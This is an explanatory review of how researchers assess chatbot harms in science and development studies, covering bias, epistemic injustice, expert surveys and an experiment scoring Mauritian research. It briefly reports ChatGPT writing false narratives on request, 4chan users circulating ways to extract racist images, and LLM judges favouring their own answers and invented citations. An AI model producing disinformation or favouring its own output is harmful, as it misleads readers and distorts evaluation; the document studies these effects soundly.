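# How researchers assess the harms of chatbot-written text in science and development research

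## Chatbots in research and the harms attributed to them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict, and therefore produce, more text. A chatbot is an LLM that people can converse with. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have used chatbots to draft and shorten papers, summarise literature, write code, sort interviews into categories and judge other people's work. Some use them in development research, which studies poverty, inequality, aid and social change, mostly in low- and middle-income countries.

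Critics mainly argue that using chatbots in research reinforces biased theories, displaces human researchers, and distorts what a field knows. Researchers have tried to check each claim, and their attempts differ a good deal in what they can establish.

### How a chatbot produces text

An LLM writes one token, a word or a piece of one, at a time. It computes how likely each possible token is to follow the text so far, adds one of the likelier ones and repeats the process. Training sets these probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the training texts, many of them copied from the web. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, describe the output as a blend of memorisation, where a model repeats patterns from its data, and synthesis, where it recombines them. Memorisation can reproduce a falsehood found on many web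 pages, and synthesis can produce a plausible but false sentence that appears in no source. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for content that a model invents and presents as fact.

The answers therefore lean towards what is most common in the training texts. A few languages dominate those texts, according to the World Bank's World Development Report for 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. An explanation of poverty that economists have published in English thousands of times will usually influence the prediction more than one that circulates in Quechua.

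Human raters then compare the model's answers, and developers tune the model towards those the raters prefer. Some laboratories also train models on written principles. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that such documents rely on words like "biased" and "legitimate", which reasonable people interpret differently. Tuning can soften a slant in the training data or introduce a new one.

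Many chatbots now have a search tool that fetches web pages and adds them to the model's input, so the answer depends on those pages as well as on training. Searching adds recent facts and gives the reader links to check. It doesn't remove the lean, because a search ranking determines which pages are fetched and the model's own predictions still determine what goes into the answer. The pages may also contradict what the model would have produced without them. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes experiments on this kind of conflict, using documents that contradict advanced knowledge the models demonstrably have. The experiments vary the subject, the format of the evidence and the potential for real-world harm. If a chatbot follows one source without mentioning the disagreement, the reader won't know there was one, even if the chatbot followed the right source.

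### How the text enters research

The World Bank report on AI opens with a disclosure of how its team used the technology. The team ran seven models from four companies, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek Chat, to label unstructured data and assign pieces of text to categories. It used the Bank's internal chatbot interface, with ChatGPT 5 and Copilot, to make earlier drafts clearer and shorter, and an OpenAI image generator to produce the cover. The team states that it closely monitored all of this use and that people developed and verified every analytical judgment, policy interpretation and conclusion.

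This gives clerical work to the machine and judgement to the staff, but the two are harder to separate than they look. Sorting government AI projects into the report's categories, such as "decision support" and "early warning systems", takes a small judgement each time, whether or not a model did it here. Shortening a draft also means choosing what to drop. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a similar point about interview research, where analysts argue over awkward extracts and put those that don't fit under "miscellaneous" until the categories improve. Automatic labelling can skip that argument. The Bank's statement gives no error rate for the labels and doesn't identify the data, so readers have to take the monitoring on trust.

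### Rival explanations of poverty

Understanding the charge that chatbots reinforce a biased theory requires knowing which theories development studies offers. This academic field took shape in the 1950s and 1960s as colonies became independent. Sumner (2022), in *What is Development Studies?*, finds that its members broadly agree on working across disciplines and wanting to solve real problems, but disagree on what good development is and whether it is possible.

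According to modernisation theory, poor countries are at an early point on a path that rich countries have already taken. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) described five stages, from "the traditional society" through "take-off" to "the age of high mass consumption".

Dependency theorists reject the idea that all countries follow the same path to development. In *The Development of Underdevelopment*, Frank (1966) argued that the same spread of capitalism enriched some countries and made others poor by tying them to the rich ones as satellites. "The now developed countries were never underdeveloped, though they may have been undeveloped," he wrote. Frank's essay is the best-known text, but an article published by the Development Studies Association argues against equating the tradition with him, since most dependency scholars worked in the Global South (the poorer and formerly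 colonised countries).

The market-led view holds that poverty persists where governments overspend, close their borders to trade and hinder private business. In *What Washington Means by Policy Reform*, Williamson (1990) set out what officials in Washington wanted from indebted Latin American governments. His ten recommendations became known as the "Washington Consensus", though according to a paper for an IMF conference, there was no clear consensus and countries interpreted the ideas very differently.

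Post-development writers, as Sumner (2024) summarises them in *Unity in Diversity?*, hold that Western-style modernisation is neither possible nor desirable for the Global South, and that depicting the region as inferior helped to justify subordinating it. They look for alternatives in local and Indigenous movements. Supporters of degrowth, an allied position, want rich countries to plan for less production and consumption and to stop treating economic growth as the measure of progress.

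These theories often agree on the facts but differ on how those facts explain development. For example, Rostow and Frank both give foreign intrusion a large role. Rostow argued that it wounded national pride and so sped up modernisation, while Frank argued that it created the underdevelopment that modernisation was supposed to cure. A chatbot's answer can therefore mention colonialism and still rely entirely on one theory.

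A chatbot reinforces a biased theory if it presents one of these explanations as the straightforward account more often than it should. It is difficult to decide how often it should. Sumner sorts current development studies into four schools that answer basic questions differently, and reports that their members tend to attend different conference sessions. He bases this on 25 years in the field, not on a count of publications. He also notes that many in the field defined it in opposition to orthodox economics, so a market-led answer that looks normal to an economist may look slanted to a development studies scholar.

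The published record is not a neutral standard for judging chatbots either. A review by Patel (2020), which Sumner cites, found that 32 of 9,280 papers in development journals contained the words "race", "racial" or "racism". A chatbot that mirrored this literature would hardly mention race. *Decolonising Development Studies* makes the related claim that modernisation theory has underpinned Western development institutions since the Second World War. Those institutions publish a lot of freely available text, so if the claim is right, some of the slant in chatbot answers probably predates chatbots.

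### Epistemic and societal harm

Epistemic harm is damage to what people know, how they come to know it, or whose knowledge counts. One example comes from a study of Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), which the World Bank report describes. In the six months after pupils first used AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and their marks in monthly classroom exams fell by 20 percent. Exam marks fell less among pupils who kept spending as long on homework as before. They fell most among the earliest users, who later recovered part of the loss, so the technology alone doesn't determine the damage.

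Societal harm, such as lost jobs, worse policy or lost trust in science, falls on people or institutions outside the text. The same World Bank report cites evidence that exposure to AI has disproportionately cut demand for entry-level workers in the US software and service sectors. This can happen without anyone believing something false. *LLM Harms* (2025), a taxonomy, makes a similar distinction, placing economic disruption under "societal and systemic harms" and poor reliability under the direct harms of a model's output.

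One kind of harm can lead to the other. If firms stop hiring beginners, the World Bank team argues, fewer people acquire the experience that experts need to spot a machine's mistakes. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that when enough individuals hand their reasoning over to a reliable model, the whole community's beliefs rest on weaker justification, even if the model is right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) coins the word "Epistemia" for when plausible language replaces evaluation and gives people "the experience of knowing without the labor of judgment". Both papers make conceptual arguments and don't establish how often researchers actually stop checking.

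### Epistemic injustice

Some epistemic harms also wrong particular people. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wronging people as knowers, although critics have objected that she gave too little credit to Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas. Fricker distinguished two types. Testimonial injustice is giving someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. Kay and colleagues use the case of Flint, Michigan, where authorities dismissed residents' reports of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water until academic investigators found alarming levels of lead. Hermeneutical injustice arises when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of a group's experiences, such as those of transgender people in places where gender variance is not widely understood.

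Kay and colleagues propose that AI systems which generate text and images add four forms:

- Amplified testimonial injustice: a model repeats prejudiced accounts from its training data to a large audience. In January 2023 the company NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write up 100 known false narratives, and it complied with 80. One answer, written as requested from the viewpoint of the Chinese Communist Party, denied the internment of Uyghurs.
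- Manipulative testimonial injustice: people use a model on purpose to discredit a group. Users of the forum 4chan circulated instructions for getting racist propaganda out of Microsoft's image generator.
- Hermeneutical ignorance: a model misportrays experiences that it has no adequate framework for. The image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the same broad American grin.
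- Hermeneutical access injustice: people get worse or different information because of who they are. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in particular airstrikes and got higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew for Israeli strikes.

The four forms are useful for sorting complaints, but the cases are limited as evidence. All of them date from 2023 and concern systems that their makers have since replaced. NewsGuard had requested the falsehoods, which is why Kay and colleagues call its test a simulation of misinformation. None of the four cases includes a measure of whether readers then gave anyone's testimony less credit. The access form looks the most pressing in development research because many of the people studied speak languages that are scarce in the training data.

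### Errors, slants and sameness

Complaints about chatbot text tend to run together three faults that call for different checks.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why Brazil's Northeast is poor. If the answer credits Frank with a book he never wrote, it contains a false statement that a librarian can check. Fabricated references are the best-known example of this kind of error. If the answer lists only poor schools, bad roads and weak local government, every item may be true and the selection may still be slanted, since a dependency theorist would have started with the region's history as an export economy. Fact-checking cannot detect this slant, so the critic needs a standard for what a fair selection contains.

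Suppose the answer is accurate and treats each theory fairly, but ten thousand students receive nearly the same one, with the same authors in the same order. The texts as a set lose variety, even though no single text is at fault. This loss is called homogenisation, and it becomes visible only when someone compares many texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues draw a similar distinction for disputed terms, using "epistemic narrowing" when one user no longer sees the reasonable alternatives and "monoculture" when different models all resolve a term in the same way.

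A remedy for one harm can worsen another. For example, a developer could correct a slant by tuning every answer towards one approved balance, which would make the answers more alike.

### Ways of assessing harm

Expert polling means asking people who know a field what harms they have seen or expect, so it can cover harms that have not happened yet. In a Delphi study, the experts answer in several rounds, seeing the group's earlier answers before each new one. The results are informed opinion and depend on who is on the panel and what they have experienced. For example, in a survey of teachers in 51 countries, more than 80 percent agreed that AI can make inappropriate or incorrect recommendations, but this concern was weaker in lower-middle-income countries. The World Bank team suggests that teachers there may have had less exposure to AI. Only three lower-middle-income countries and no low-income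 countries took part.

In an output audit, a researcher puts many set questions to a chatbot and counts patterns in the answers rather than relying on opinion. Because the researcher controls the questions, an audit can isolate a cause. Kazenwadel and Steinert asked the same questions in different languages, so language is the natural explanation for the gap in the numbers. However, the questions may not resemble what people really ask, and the results soon go out of date because companies replace their models every few months. Audits also examine only the text. Measuring its effect on readers requires experiments with people, and those have mostly been small and short. The World Bank report notes that in one widely discussed study of brain activity during essay writing, the more drastic conclusions about long-term decline are based on 18 participants.

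Researchers compare machine output with a human benchmark, meaning work by human experts on the same task, to learn whether a person would have done better, which counting patterns doesn't reveal. This is the most direct test of whether a machine could take over a piece of research, and it can show where the machine fails, for instance in finding sources rather than summarising them. It works best where there is a right answer. Where two competent analysts would label the same interview differently, a mismatch may be an error or just another reading. The comparison is then hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how far the humans agreed with each other. A machine that matches the benchmark may still do harm if junior researchers used to learn their trade by doing that task.

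Studies of published papers track what has happened in a field, such as how many papers appear, their topics and wording, and whom they cite. They are the natural way to detect a loss of variety, but they can't easily show whether chatbots caused it. Authors don't always disclose chatbot use, so researchers infer it from telltale words or detection software, and both make mistakes. According to the World Bank report, within months of ChatGPT's launch such software flagged at least one essay as machine-written for 60 percent of applicants to a teaching fellowship in Ghana. Nobody can tell how many of those applicants used a chatbot without knowing how often the software flags human prose. Even perfect detection wouldn't establish that chatbots caused a change, because scientists who adopt them may differ from those who don't, and a change that follows the arrival of chatbots may have another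 cause.

Researchers use simulation to study what no one can observe yet. They write down assumptions about how people or programs behave and work out the consequences, either mathematically or by running a computer model. Acemoglu and coauthors (2026), whose work the World Bank report summarises, assume that people learn in order to solve particular problems, such as choosing a pension, and that general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, builds up as a by-product. In their model, if AI gives good enough advice on the particular problem, people stop learning and general knowledge builds up more slowly. A "knowledge collapse" could therefore happen even though each person acts sensibly. Only observation can test the assumption that people stop learning.

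## What panels of experts predicted for science

The first assessments of how LLMs would affect science were forecasts, because there was hardly any use to observe. Seven researchers at the University of Michigan published one on 27 April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A group in Berlin polled 72 experts in the first months after that release. Both forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

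### Reasoning from older technologies

In *What's in the Chatterbox?*, Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues (2022) used what they call the analogical case study method. They looked for past technologies that resembled LLMs in form, function or impact, examined how those had affected the people around them, and expected LLMs to have similar effects. The method draws on science and technology studies, whose scholars have found recurring patterns in how societies develop and adopt technologies. It suits a technology that few people have tried. In April 2022, even GPT-3, the OpenAI model the team mentions most often, was open only to developers who applied for paid access.

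Okerlund and colleagues made four main predictions about science, one of which was a crisis of credibility. Editors struggle to find scientists willing to do peer review, the unpaid vetting of other people's papers, so the team expected editors to hand some of it to LLMs. As a precedent, they cited the US Patent Office, which Congress required in 1836 to employ examiners with scientific training. The examiners found that very few applications deserved a patent, and patent agents and lawyers protested until the office's administrators persuaded the examiners to lower their standards. The team concluded that powerful professions resist evaluation from outside. They therefore expected scientists to distrust machine reviewers and the public to doubt results that machines had approved. The analogy is loose, because the patent agents were fighting examiners who were too strict, whereas an overworked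 scientist might welcome a quick and lenient reviewer.

The team also expected LLMs to reinforce a public myth that scientific findings are objective and free of values. Plain-language summaries tend to leave out caveats and error rates, and readers used to such summaries feel let down by real science. Journalism about early mouse studies already creates false hopes of treatments for people. Shobita Parthasarathy, one of the seven authors, added in a Scientific American interview, *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science*, that each user would get an individual version of the science and that some researchers would use LLMs to write fake papers.

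The third prediction concerned open access, the movement to make research free to read. The team thought publishers, which own most recent journal articles, would build their own LLMs from these texts and bundle them with the subscriptions that universities had begun to cancel. Myriad Genetics had used private data in a comparable way after it lost its US monopoly on testing for breast-cancer genes in 2013. Patients and doctors still preferred its tests because only Myriad had a large private database for interpreting the results.

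The team based its fourth prediction, stronger Anglo-American dominance, more on the models' training data than on history. The big models learned mostly from English text and to a lesser extent from Chinese. The team therefore expected translation to be poor, and predicted that scientists in other countries would try it, find it full of errors and stop. These scientists would keep using LLMs to polish their English, which would help them publish but also entrench English as the language of science, along with American and British priorities. The team also expected citations to fall, because researchers would treat an LLM's answer as general knowledge that needs no credit. It compared this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists in the Global South feared that richer laboratories would publish from their shared virus data without citing them.

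The team gives no rule for choosing precedents. With enough technologies to pick from, people can usually find a precedent for the outcome they already fear. Spell-checkers are a less worrying precedent, since they also changed how scientists write but caused no crisis of trust.

### The Berlin Delphi study

Fecher, Hebing and colleagues (2023), in *Friend or foe?*, sought researchers who worked on science, technology and society and were interested in LLMs, recruiting through their own professional networks, institutional mailing lists and an international association of internet research centres. In the first round, 72 people answered 12 open questions, and the team sorted the answers into categories. In the second round, 52 of them answered 11 questions, most of which involved ranking those categories.

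Delphi studies normally continue until opinions settle. This one stopped after two rounds, and the experts didn't go through the process of ranking the risks, seeing each other's rankings and then reconsidering. Its results are therefore closer to a poll of well-informed people than to a consensus.

The experts ranked wrong information first among the limitations of LLMs. One had seen ChatGPT attach invented titles to the names of real scholars. Untraceable sources came second, and lack of specificity, meaning superficial text, came third. Outdated information and a lack of creativity ranked far lower.

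The experts also ranked seven risks for science. A risk received four points for each first-place ranking, two for each second and one for each third. The results below come from the tables that Fecher and colleagues published with their preprint.

| Risk | Experts ranking it first | Experts ranking it in their top three | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces bias and dominant voices | 18 | 31 | 93 |
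| Increases disinformation | 8 | 35 | 67 |
| Overburdens peer review and other quality checks | 8 | 22 | 54 |
| Encourages misconduct | 5 | 23 | 48 |
| Reduces originality | 6 | 17 | 41 |
| Increases dependence on commercial providers | 5 | 15 | 33 |
| Reinforces inequalities | 2 | 13 | 28 |

Bias scored the most points, but more experts put disinformation in their top three, so which one ranks first depends on the scoring method. Inequality, which the questionnaire illustrated with people who can't afford the tools, came last, which makes it harder to cite the panel as evidence of harm to poorer countries.

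Fecher and colleagues also report a worry that chatbots will widen the divide between researchers with and without technical skill. The evidence for this is thin, because the second round had no item on a skills divide and the experts ranked technical know-how last among four competencies that researchers need.

The study's best-known finding is that the panel thought the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. Fecher and colleagues write that a majority held this view, but their table shows that exactly half agreed (26 of 52), while 15 were neutral and 11 disagreed. In the press release on the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the finding became a claim that the positive effects "clearly outweigh" the negative ones. The study supports the weaker claim that supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one and that many experts were undecided.

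Of the 52 panellists, 39 thought LLMs would amplify disinformation, so at least 13 of the supporters must have thought so too. They may have thought that the time saved on paperwork, which the panel ranked as the main benefit, outweighed that risk. Fecher and colleagues acknowledge that their recruiting may have favoured people who are comfortable with technology.

### A larger survey of medical researchers

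A few months later, in July and August 2023, Ng, Maduranayagam and colleagues ran a much larger survey for *Attitudes and perceptions of medical researchers towards the use of artificial intelligence* (2024). They emailed 61,560 researchers who had recently published medical papers. Only 4.0 percent responded, and 2,165 researchers in 95 countries completed the survey.

Of those who answered each question, 60.4 percent expected chatbots to have a positive effect on research and 18.6 percent a negative one. Two thirds agreed that chatbots reduce workload and administrative burden. But 71.9 percent agreed that chatbots produce biased or skewed data, 73.0 percent that they weaken accountability, and 77.2 percent that their output is hard to validate because nobody understands how they produce it.

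This result resembles the Berlin one, with general optimism and a long list of worries, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both surveys reached people who were willing to answer questions about chatbots in 2023, when people were reading much the same commentary. Answers about what respondents had done or seen themselves are more dependable. For example, 44.5 percent had used a chatbot in their research, while 11.4 percent said their institution offered training and 9.9 percent said it had a policy. The low response rate affects those figures too, since people with no interest in chatbots had little reason to reply.

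### Four groups that disagree

In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) asked four groups with different views to explain their reasons, which a percentage doesn't record, and then to respond to one another.

Eric Schulz and his co-authors regard an LLM as a knowledgeable research assistant who sometimes makes mistakes. They think the existing rules of good practice are enough, because scientists already check their assistants' work. The group had GPT-4 write the first draft of its contribution from meeting notes. They worry most that companies change their models without notice. The group once failed to reproduce its own results for this reason, and it wants scientists to use open models that they can run themselves.

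Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West reply that a tool, unlike an assistant, can't take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it. They argue that an LLM models how words are distributed in text, not the information a reader gets from it. When it writes a literature review, it produces a claim and then predicts a citation that might accompany such a claim, whereas a scholar works from the source to the claim. They also expect less variety in science if everyone asks the same few models for hypotheses. Schulz's group objects that this account leaves out the later training on human feedback, which makes the models much more capable.

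Marco Marelli and his co-authors would let authors use LLMs as long as they disclose which model they used and how, and take responsibility for the result. They argue that a ban would only lead people to use LLMs in secret. They also warn that the models mostly reflect people in rich Western democracies, that the best versions are usually behind a paywall, and that checking the text may take as long as writing it would have.

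Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman would still reserve choosing scientific problems and understanding the answers for people, even if the technical faults disappeared. Schulz's group disagrees about the first, and would let a system choose topics if it proved good at picking fruitful ones.

Schulz's group and Bender's group both conclude that science needs no new rules. Schulz's group thinks the current rules permit careful use of LLMs, while Bender's thinks they already forbid most use, because having an LLM write a first draft amounts to plagiarism and using one in place of a human subject amounts to fabricating data.

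Binz and colleagues identify the main dispute as what LLMs can do. In their introduction, they mention that the best models failed to multiply two four-digit numbers unless they could write code, and they quote the mathematician Terence Tao's 2023 forecast that AI would be a "trustworthy co-author" by 2026. AI models have since settled conjectures that had been open for decades, so "a fancy parlor trick", the phrase Bender's group used for what LLMs do, no longer describes it well. This progress doesn't affect the group's argument about responsibility or Botvinick and Gershman's argument about what science is for, because neither depends on how capable the models are.

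### Comparing the forecasts with later events

The Michigan team was most clearly wrong about translation. In the 2023 survey by Ng and colleagues, 65.9 percent of respondents thought chatbots would help translate research materials. Even Bender's group, which rejects most scientific uses, accepts that LLMs may be adequate for machine translation. The forecast could still be right for languages with few digital texts, and the survey can't rule that out because it excluded people who don't read English.

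The team was half right about publishers. Elsevier launched an AI tool built on its Scopus database in 2024, much as they had expected. But they thought publishers were unlikely to sell their texts to technology companies, and that same year Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced such a deal with Microsoft. Parthasarathy had raised this possibility in her interview but thought it unlikely. Neither the tool nor the deal shows whether open access has suffered as a result.

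The evidence on credibility is mixed. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, an LLM for scientific work, and withdrew it after three days because researchers had found that it made up papers and attributed some to real authors. That fits the prediction that scientists would be distrustful. Researchers have been more receptive to machine feedback on papers. In a study that Schulz's group cites, Liang and colleagues gave researchers GPT-4's comments on their own papers. More than half found the comments helpful, and 82.4 percent found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. However, a scientist who accepts advice from a machine may still object to using one to decide what gets published, which was the use the Michigan team had in mind. The US National Institutes of Health prohibit LLMs in peer review to protect confidential manuscripts, so the prediction remains untested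 there.

The prediction about citations assumed that LLMs couldn't name their sources. Chatbots with search tools now link to their sources, which weakens the argument. The team had also considered models that could cite sources, and expected them to favour papers that are already highly cited.

The predictions about public myths and Anglo-American dominance remain unresolved. Testing the first would require separating the effect of machine summaries on public trust from the effects of politics and the pandemic. The second requires evidence about which topics and places receive attention, which the language of the training data doesn't provide.

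The Berlin panel ranked outdated information low among the problems it considered, and search tools have since mostly solved it. Researchers can check whether machine-written papers overburden peer review by counting submissions and publications. The panel's firmest opinion, held by 43 of the 52 experts, was that LLMs won't replace scientists in the long run. That opinion now carries less weight because the experts formed it when the leading chatbot was inventing references. But it hasn't been proved wrong, since a job can survive the automation of many of its tasks.

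### How much agreement among experts is worth

Whoever selects the panel influences the result. The Berlin team recruited through its own contacts. The Michigan authors belong to a programme focused on equity, so it is less surprising that many of the harms they predicted are harms to equity, though those predictions may still be right. Binz and colleagues chose their four groups to cover a broad range of opinion, so their paper doesn't show how common each view is. Ng and colleagues caution that most of their answers came from high-income countries and that researchers in low-income countries may use chatbots quite differently. Evidence of what development scholars themselves object to has to come from other sources.

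Experts may name a harm often just because it is easy to notice. In early 2023, anyone could ask ChatGPT about their own field and find an invented reference within minutes. No one can tell from their own work alone that a whole discipline's range of topics is gradually narrowing, so fewer people will mention that harm, however serious it is.

The wording of a survey can also produce agreement. Ng and colleagues offered 15 ready-made challenges, and more than 70 percent of respondents agreed with at least ten of them. One was that chatbots are limited in capturing the nuance of human thought, "which may be important in some areas of scientific research". That is hard to disagree with, and agreement doesn't measure how large the problem is. Rankings don't measure this either, because the 18 experts who put bias first might have thought all seven risks were grave or all seven were minor.

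Experts can also be right about the present and still mislead people about the future. The full report by the University of Michigan Technology Assessment Project gives the example of ALPAC, a committee that US government agencies set up in 1964 to judge whether machine translation from Russian was worth funding. The committee compared machine translations with human ones for intelligibility and fidelity, and found the human ones far better and, once editing was included, cheaper. The government largely stopped funding the research until the 1990s. ALPAC had stronger evidence than any of the panels above, because it had tested the machines against people. But those machines followed rules written by programmers, and programs that learned from large amounts of text later overtook them.

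The Michigan team's forecast about translation failed for a similar reason, but it was useful because a survey could show it was wrong. The team had predicted that scientists would try translating with LLMs and then give up. Most of the other predictions have no date or quantity. "Reinforce Anglo-American dominance", for example, could describe almost any future in which scientists keep publishing in English.

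## What development scholars and their journals object to

The Michigan team predicted stronger Anglo-American dominance. Some development scholars go further and argue that chatbots reinforce a colonial ranking of whose knowledge counts. The editors of *Development in Practice*, a journal for researchers and aid workers, organised a roundtable on this theme for the Development Studies Association (DSA) conference in Dublin in July 2026.

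### The roundtable

In the session abstract, *Slop, surveillance, and silencing*, Wu calls generative AI "a colonial, patriarchal and necropolitical tool" that raises productivity while eroding rigour and diversity. "Necropolitical" refers to the philosopher Achille Mbembe's work on the power to decide who lives and who dies. "Slop" is slang for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. Wu writes that slop makes academic writing more alike, and that AI also makes plagiarism easier and further marginalises scholars from the Global South. Wu adds that journals are under growing pressure to adopt AI editorial tools, plagiarism detectors and productivity metrics, and that this weakens editors' independence.

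Joyce Wu convened the session with three colleagues, Emily Finlay, Rochelle Spencer and Patrick Kilby. All four work at universities in Australia, a rich country, and they were speaking about the silencing of scholars in the Global South. That is a reason to ask what those scholars think, though it doesn't make the four conveners wrong.

Little has been published about the discussion. The DSA's conference report (2026) counts 421 papers in 89 panels but doesn't mention the roundtable, and neither does the DSA's later round-up (2026) of participants' comments. EconPapers' page for *Development in Practice* lists no editorial with AI in its title in issues two to eight of 2026, although issue four includes a short article by Emil Dauncey on how AI unsettles development practice. Readers therefore have only the conference abstract, which states claims without defending them.

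The abstract cites three works: a book by Dan McQuillan on resisting AI, a magazine explainer about slop, and a feminist article. The feminist article, *The Gendered, Epistemic Injustices of Generative AI* (Barry and Stephenson, 2025), uses three case studies to illustrate how biased answers about leadership and work reinforce stereotypes of women. A writer for Bot Populi, an online magazine, adds that much feminist research is offline or hard to search, so automatic summaries are likely to miss it. Both pieces support the word "patriarchal" better than "colonial", since Barry and Stephenson's cases concern women at work, not Southern scholars or academic publishing.

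### The argument step by step

Tali Otmani (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur*, spells out the reasoning that the roundtable's abstract compresses. She is an education researcher in Toulouse whose main example is disability, but her argument covers any knowledge outside the mainstream. She borrows the term "coloniality of knowledge" from the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres, for the way dominant frameworks subordinate other ways of producing knowledge. Applied to development research, the argument goes like this:

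1. Most training text is in English and comes from the Global North.
2. A model's output follows its training text.
3. Journals and funders adopt the models to help write, screen and judge research.
4. Existing hierarchies of knowledge therefore harden.

**Training text.** Proving that chatbots are trained mostly on Northern text would take a count of training texts by language and country, which most developers don't publish, so critics use other figures. Jaygbay (2026), in *Generative AI in Global Scientific Knowledge Production*, points out that Africa has 19 percent of the world's people and produces 1.2 percent of its scientific output. The claim is very probably right, but a region's share of published papers may differ from its share of training text, and text in English isn't necessarily Northern. *Development in Practice* itself publishes dozens of articles a year about India, Indonesia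 and Ghana, all in English. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, belongs to the company that made a content deal with Microsoft in 2024, so some of those articles may already be training data.

Evidence about chatbots' output has to come from their answers, and audits have begun to supply it. Tali Otmani relies more on how the models work. She argues that because they reproduce statistical regularities, they are inherently conservative and poorly suited to questioning what most texts assume. She also cites an experiment in which Roe (2024) asked the image generator DALL-E 3 to illustrate concepts from anthropology, and it left out or marginalised non-Western traditions. She says this result also applies to text, but that is an assumption.

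She also fears a spiral in which biased models fill the web with biased text that developers use to train the next models. She cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) for this, but their findings are less pessimistic than her summary of them. They found that models deteriorate when machine-written text replaces the original human text, but not when it is added to the human text. Keeping the human text still leaves the original imbalance in place.

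To support this claim about adoption, someone would have to survey which AI tools journals and funders use and which decisions those tools affect. The roundtable's abstract names no journal that has come under pressure. Written policies on peer review mostly suggest the opposite. Both the *European Journal of Development Research* and the *Philippine Journal of Development* tell reviewers and editors not to upload confidential manuscripts to AI tools. Practice may differ from policy. In *The Risks of Saying No to AI in Global Development*, Harley (2026) reports that staff at the aid organisations he advises regularly use free chatbots to summarise evaluations and draft proposals, usually without formal guidance. Harley sells advice on AI, so he has an interest in finding that organisations need it.

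Rising submissions also give editors a reason to automate, apart from any pressure from publishers. Meijer and Webster (2026), in *An Explosion of Submissions*, report that the number of manuscripts sent to their journal, *Information Polity*, has more than doubled since 2023. There is less evidence about funders. *Beyond digital rights*, from the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain, describes AI programmes run by Canadian and German aid agencies, but funding AI projects is different from using AI to rank research proposals.

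**Hardening.** The first three claims could all be true without chatbots hardening the hierarchy. A model could favour the North no more than human editors already do, and adopting it would then leave the hierarchy unchanged. The objectors need evidence that models add to the existing bias, such as a fall in the share of Southern authors or topics beyond what the earlier trend would predict.

Tali Otmani offers two reasons to expect this. People may be less likely to challenge a machine's preferences because they look technical and neutral. And if chatbots both write papers and judge them, their biases may reinforce each other. Ye and colleagues (2024), whose tests she summarises, found that models acting as judges tended to favour longer answers, answers with references (even false ones) and answers they had written themselves. In one of their examples, a model preferred an answer with an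 invented World Bank citation to a correct answer with none. A scholar who writes concisely, without a chatbot and in a tradition with few famous references could be at a disadvantage in all three respects. However, Otmani's examples involve short answers to questions, and judging a research paper may be different.

### Scoring research by what Mauritius needs

In *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, Nunkoo and Thelwall (2026) examined whether a chatbot could judge research from a small Southern country and so free it from Northern standards. They hoped it could, a hope the roundtable's editors don't share. Nunkoo and Thelwall argue that such a country may have too few senior researchers to review everyone's work, and that citation counts mainly reflect what interests scholars in the North.

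They collected 1,566 English-language journal articles from 2015 to 2021 that had at least one author based in Mauritius. In July 2025 they gave the title and abstract of each to ChatGPT 4o-mini, with three different sets of instructions:

- Research quality: score the article for originality, significance and rigour, as the UK's national research assessment does.
- Quality for Mauritius: use the same criteria, but count significance only if it is significance for Mauritius.
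- Value to Mauritius: ignore originality and rigour, and score the article from one star for a minor contribution to the country to four for an exceptionally valuable one.

The two sets of instructions about Mauritius listed the country's main economic sectors, from sugar cane to banking. The model scored each article ten times under each set of instructions. Five times it wrote a report with a score. The other five times, Nunkoo and Thelwall weighted each possible score by the probability the model gave it, so a 60 percent chance of three stars and a 40 percent chance of two counted as 2.6. They averaged the results and compared the rankings using Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

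Adding Mauritius to the quality criteria hardly changed the ranking, but asking only about value to Mauritius produced scores with almost no correlation to the ordinary quality scores, and a slightly negative one in the social sciences. Articles with high value scores tended to have slightly fewer citations, while those with high quality scores had more. Random scoring could also produce a correlation near zero, but the two ways of obtaining the value scores agreed extremely closely, so the model was at least consistent.

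Much of that consistency may come from checking whether an article names the country. Nunkoo and Thelwall picked out the articles whose value scores were highest and lowest relative to their quality scores. In the social sciences, all of the top 50 mentioned Mauritius in the title or abstract, and none of the bottom 50 did. In the health and life sciences, the figures were 48 and 1. A keyword search could have done most of this sorting, and authors could probably raise their scores by adding a sentence about Mauritius.

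The model did sometimes recognise the relevance of papers that didn't name Mauritius, such as one on software for irrigating sugar cane. Its reasons were less reliable. It justified a high score for a paper on making cardboard from rice husks by calling rice a common crop in Mauritius, which imports nearly all its rice. The model's report on a paper about concrete made with sugar-cane ash, as quoted, goes on to discuss scaffolds for growing human tissue. Nunkoo and Thelwall present both as examples of the model inferring relevance and don't comment on either oddity.

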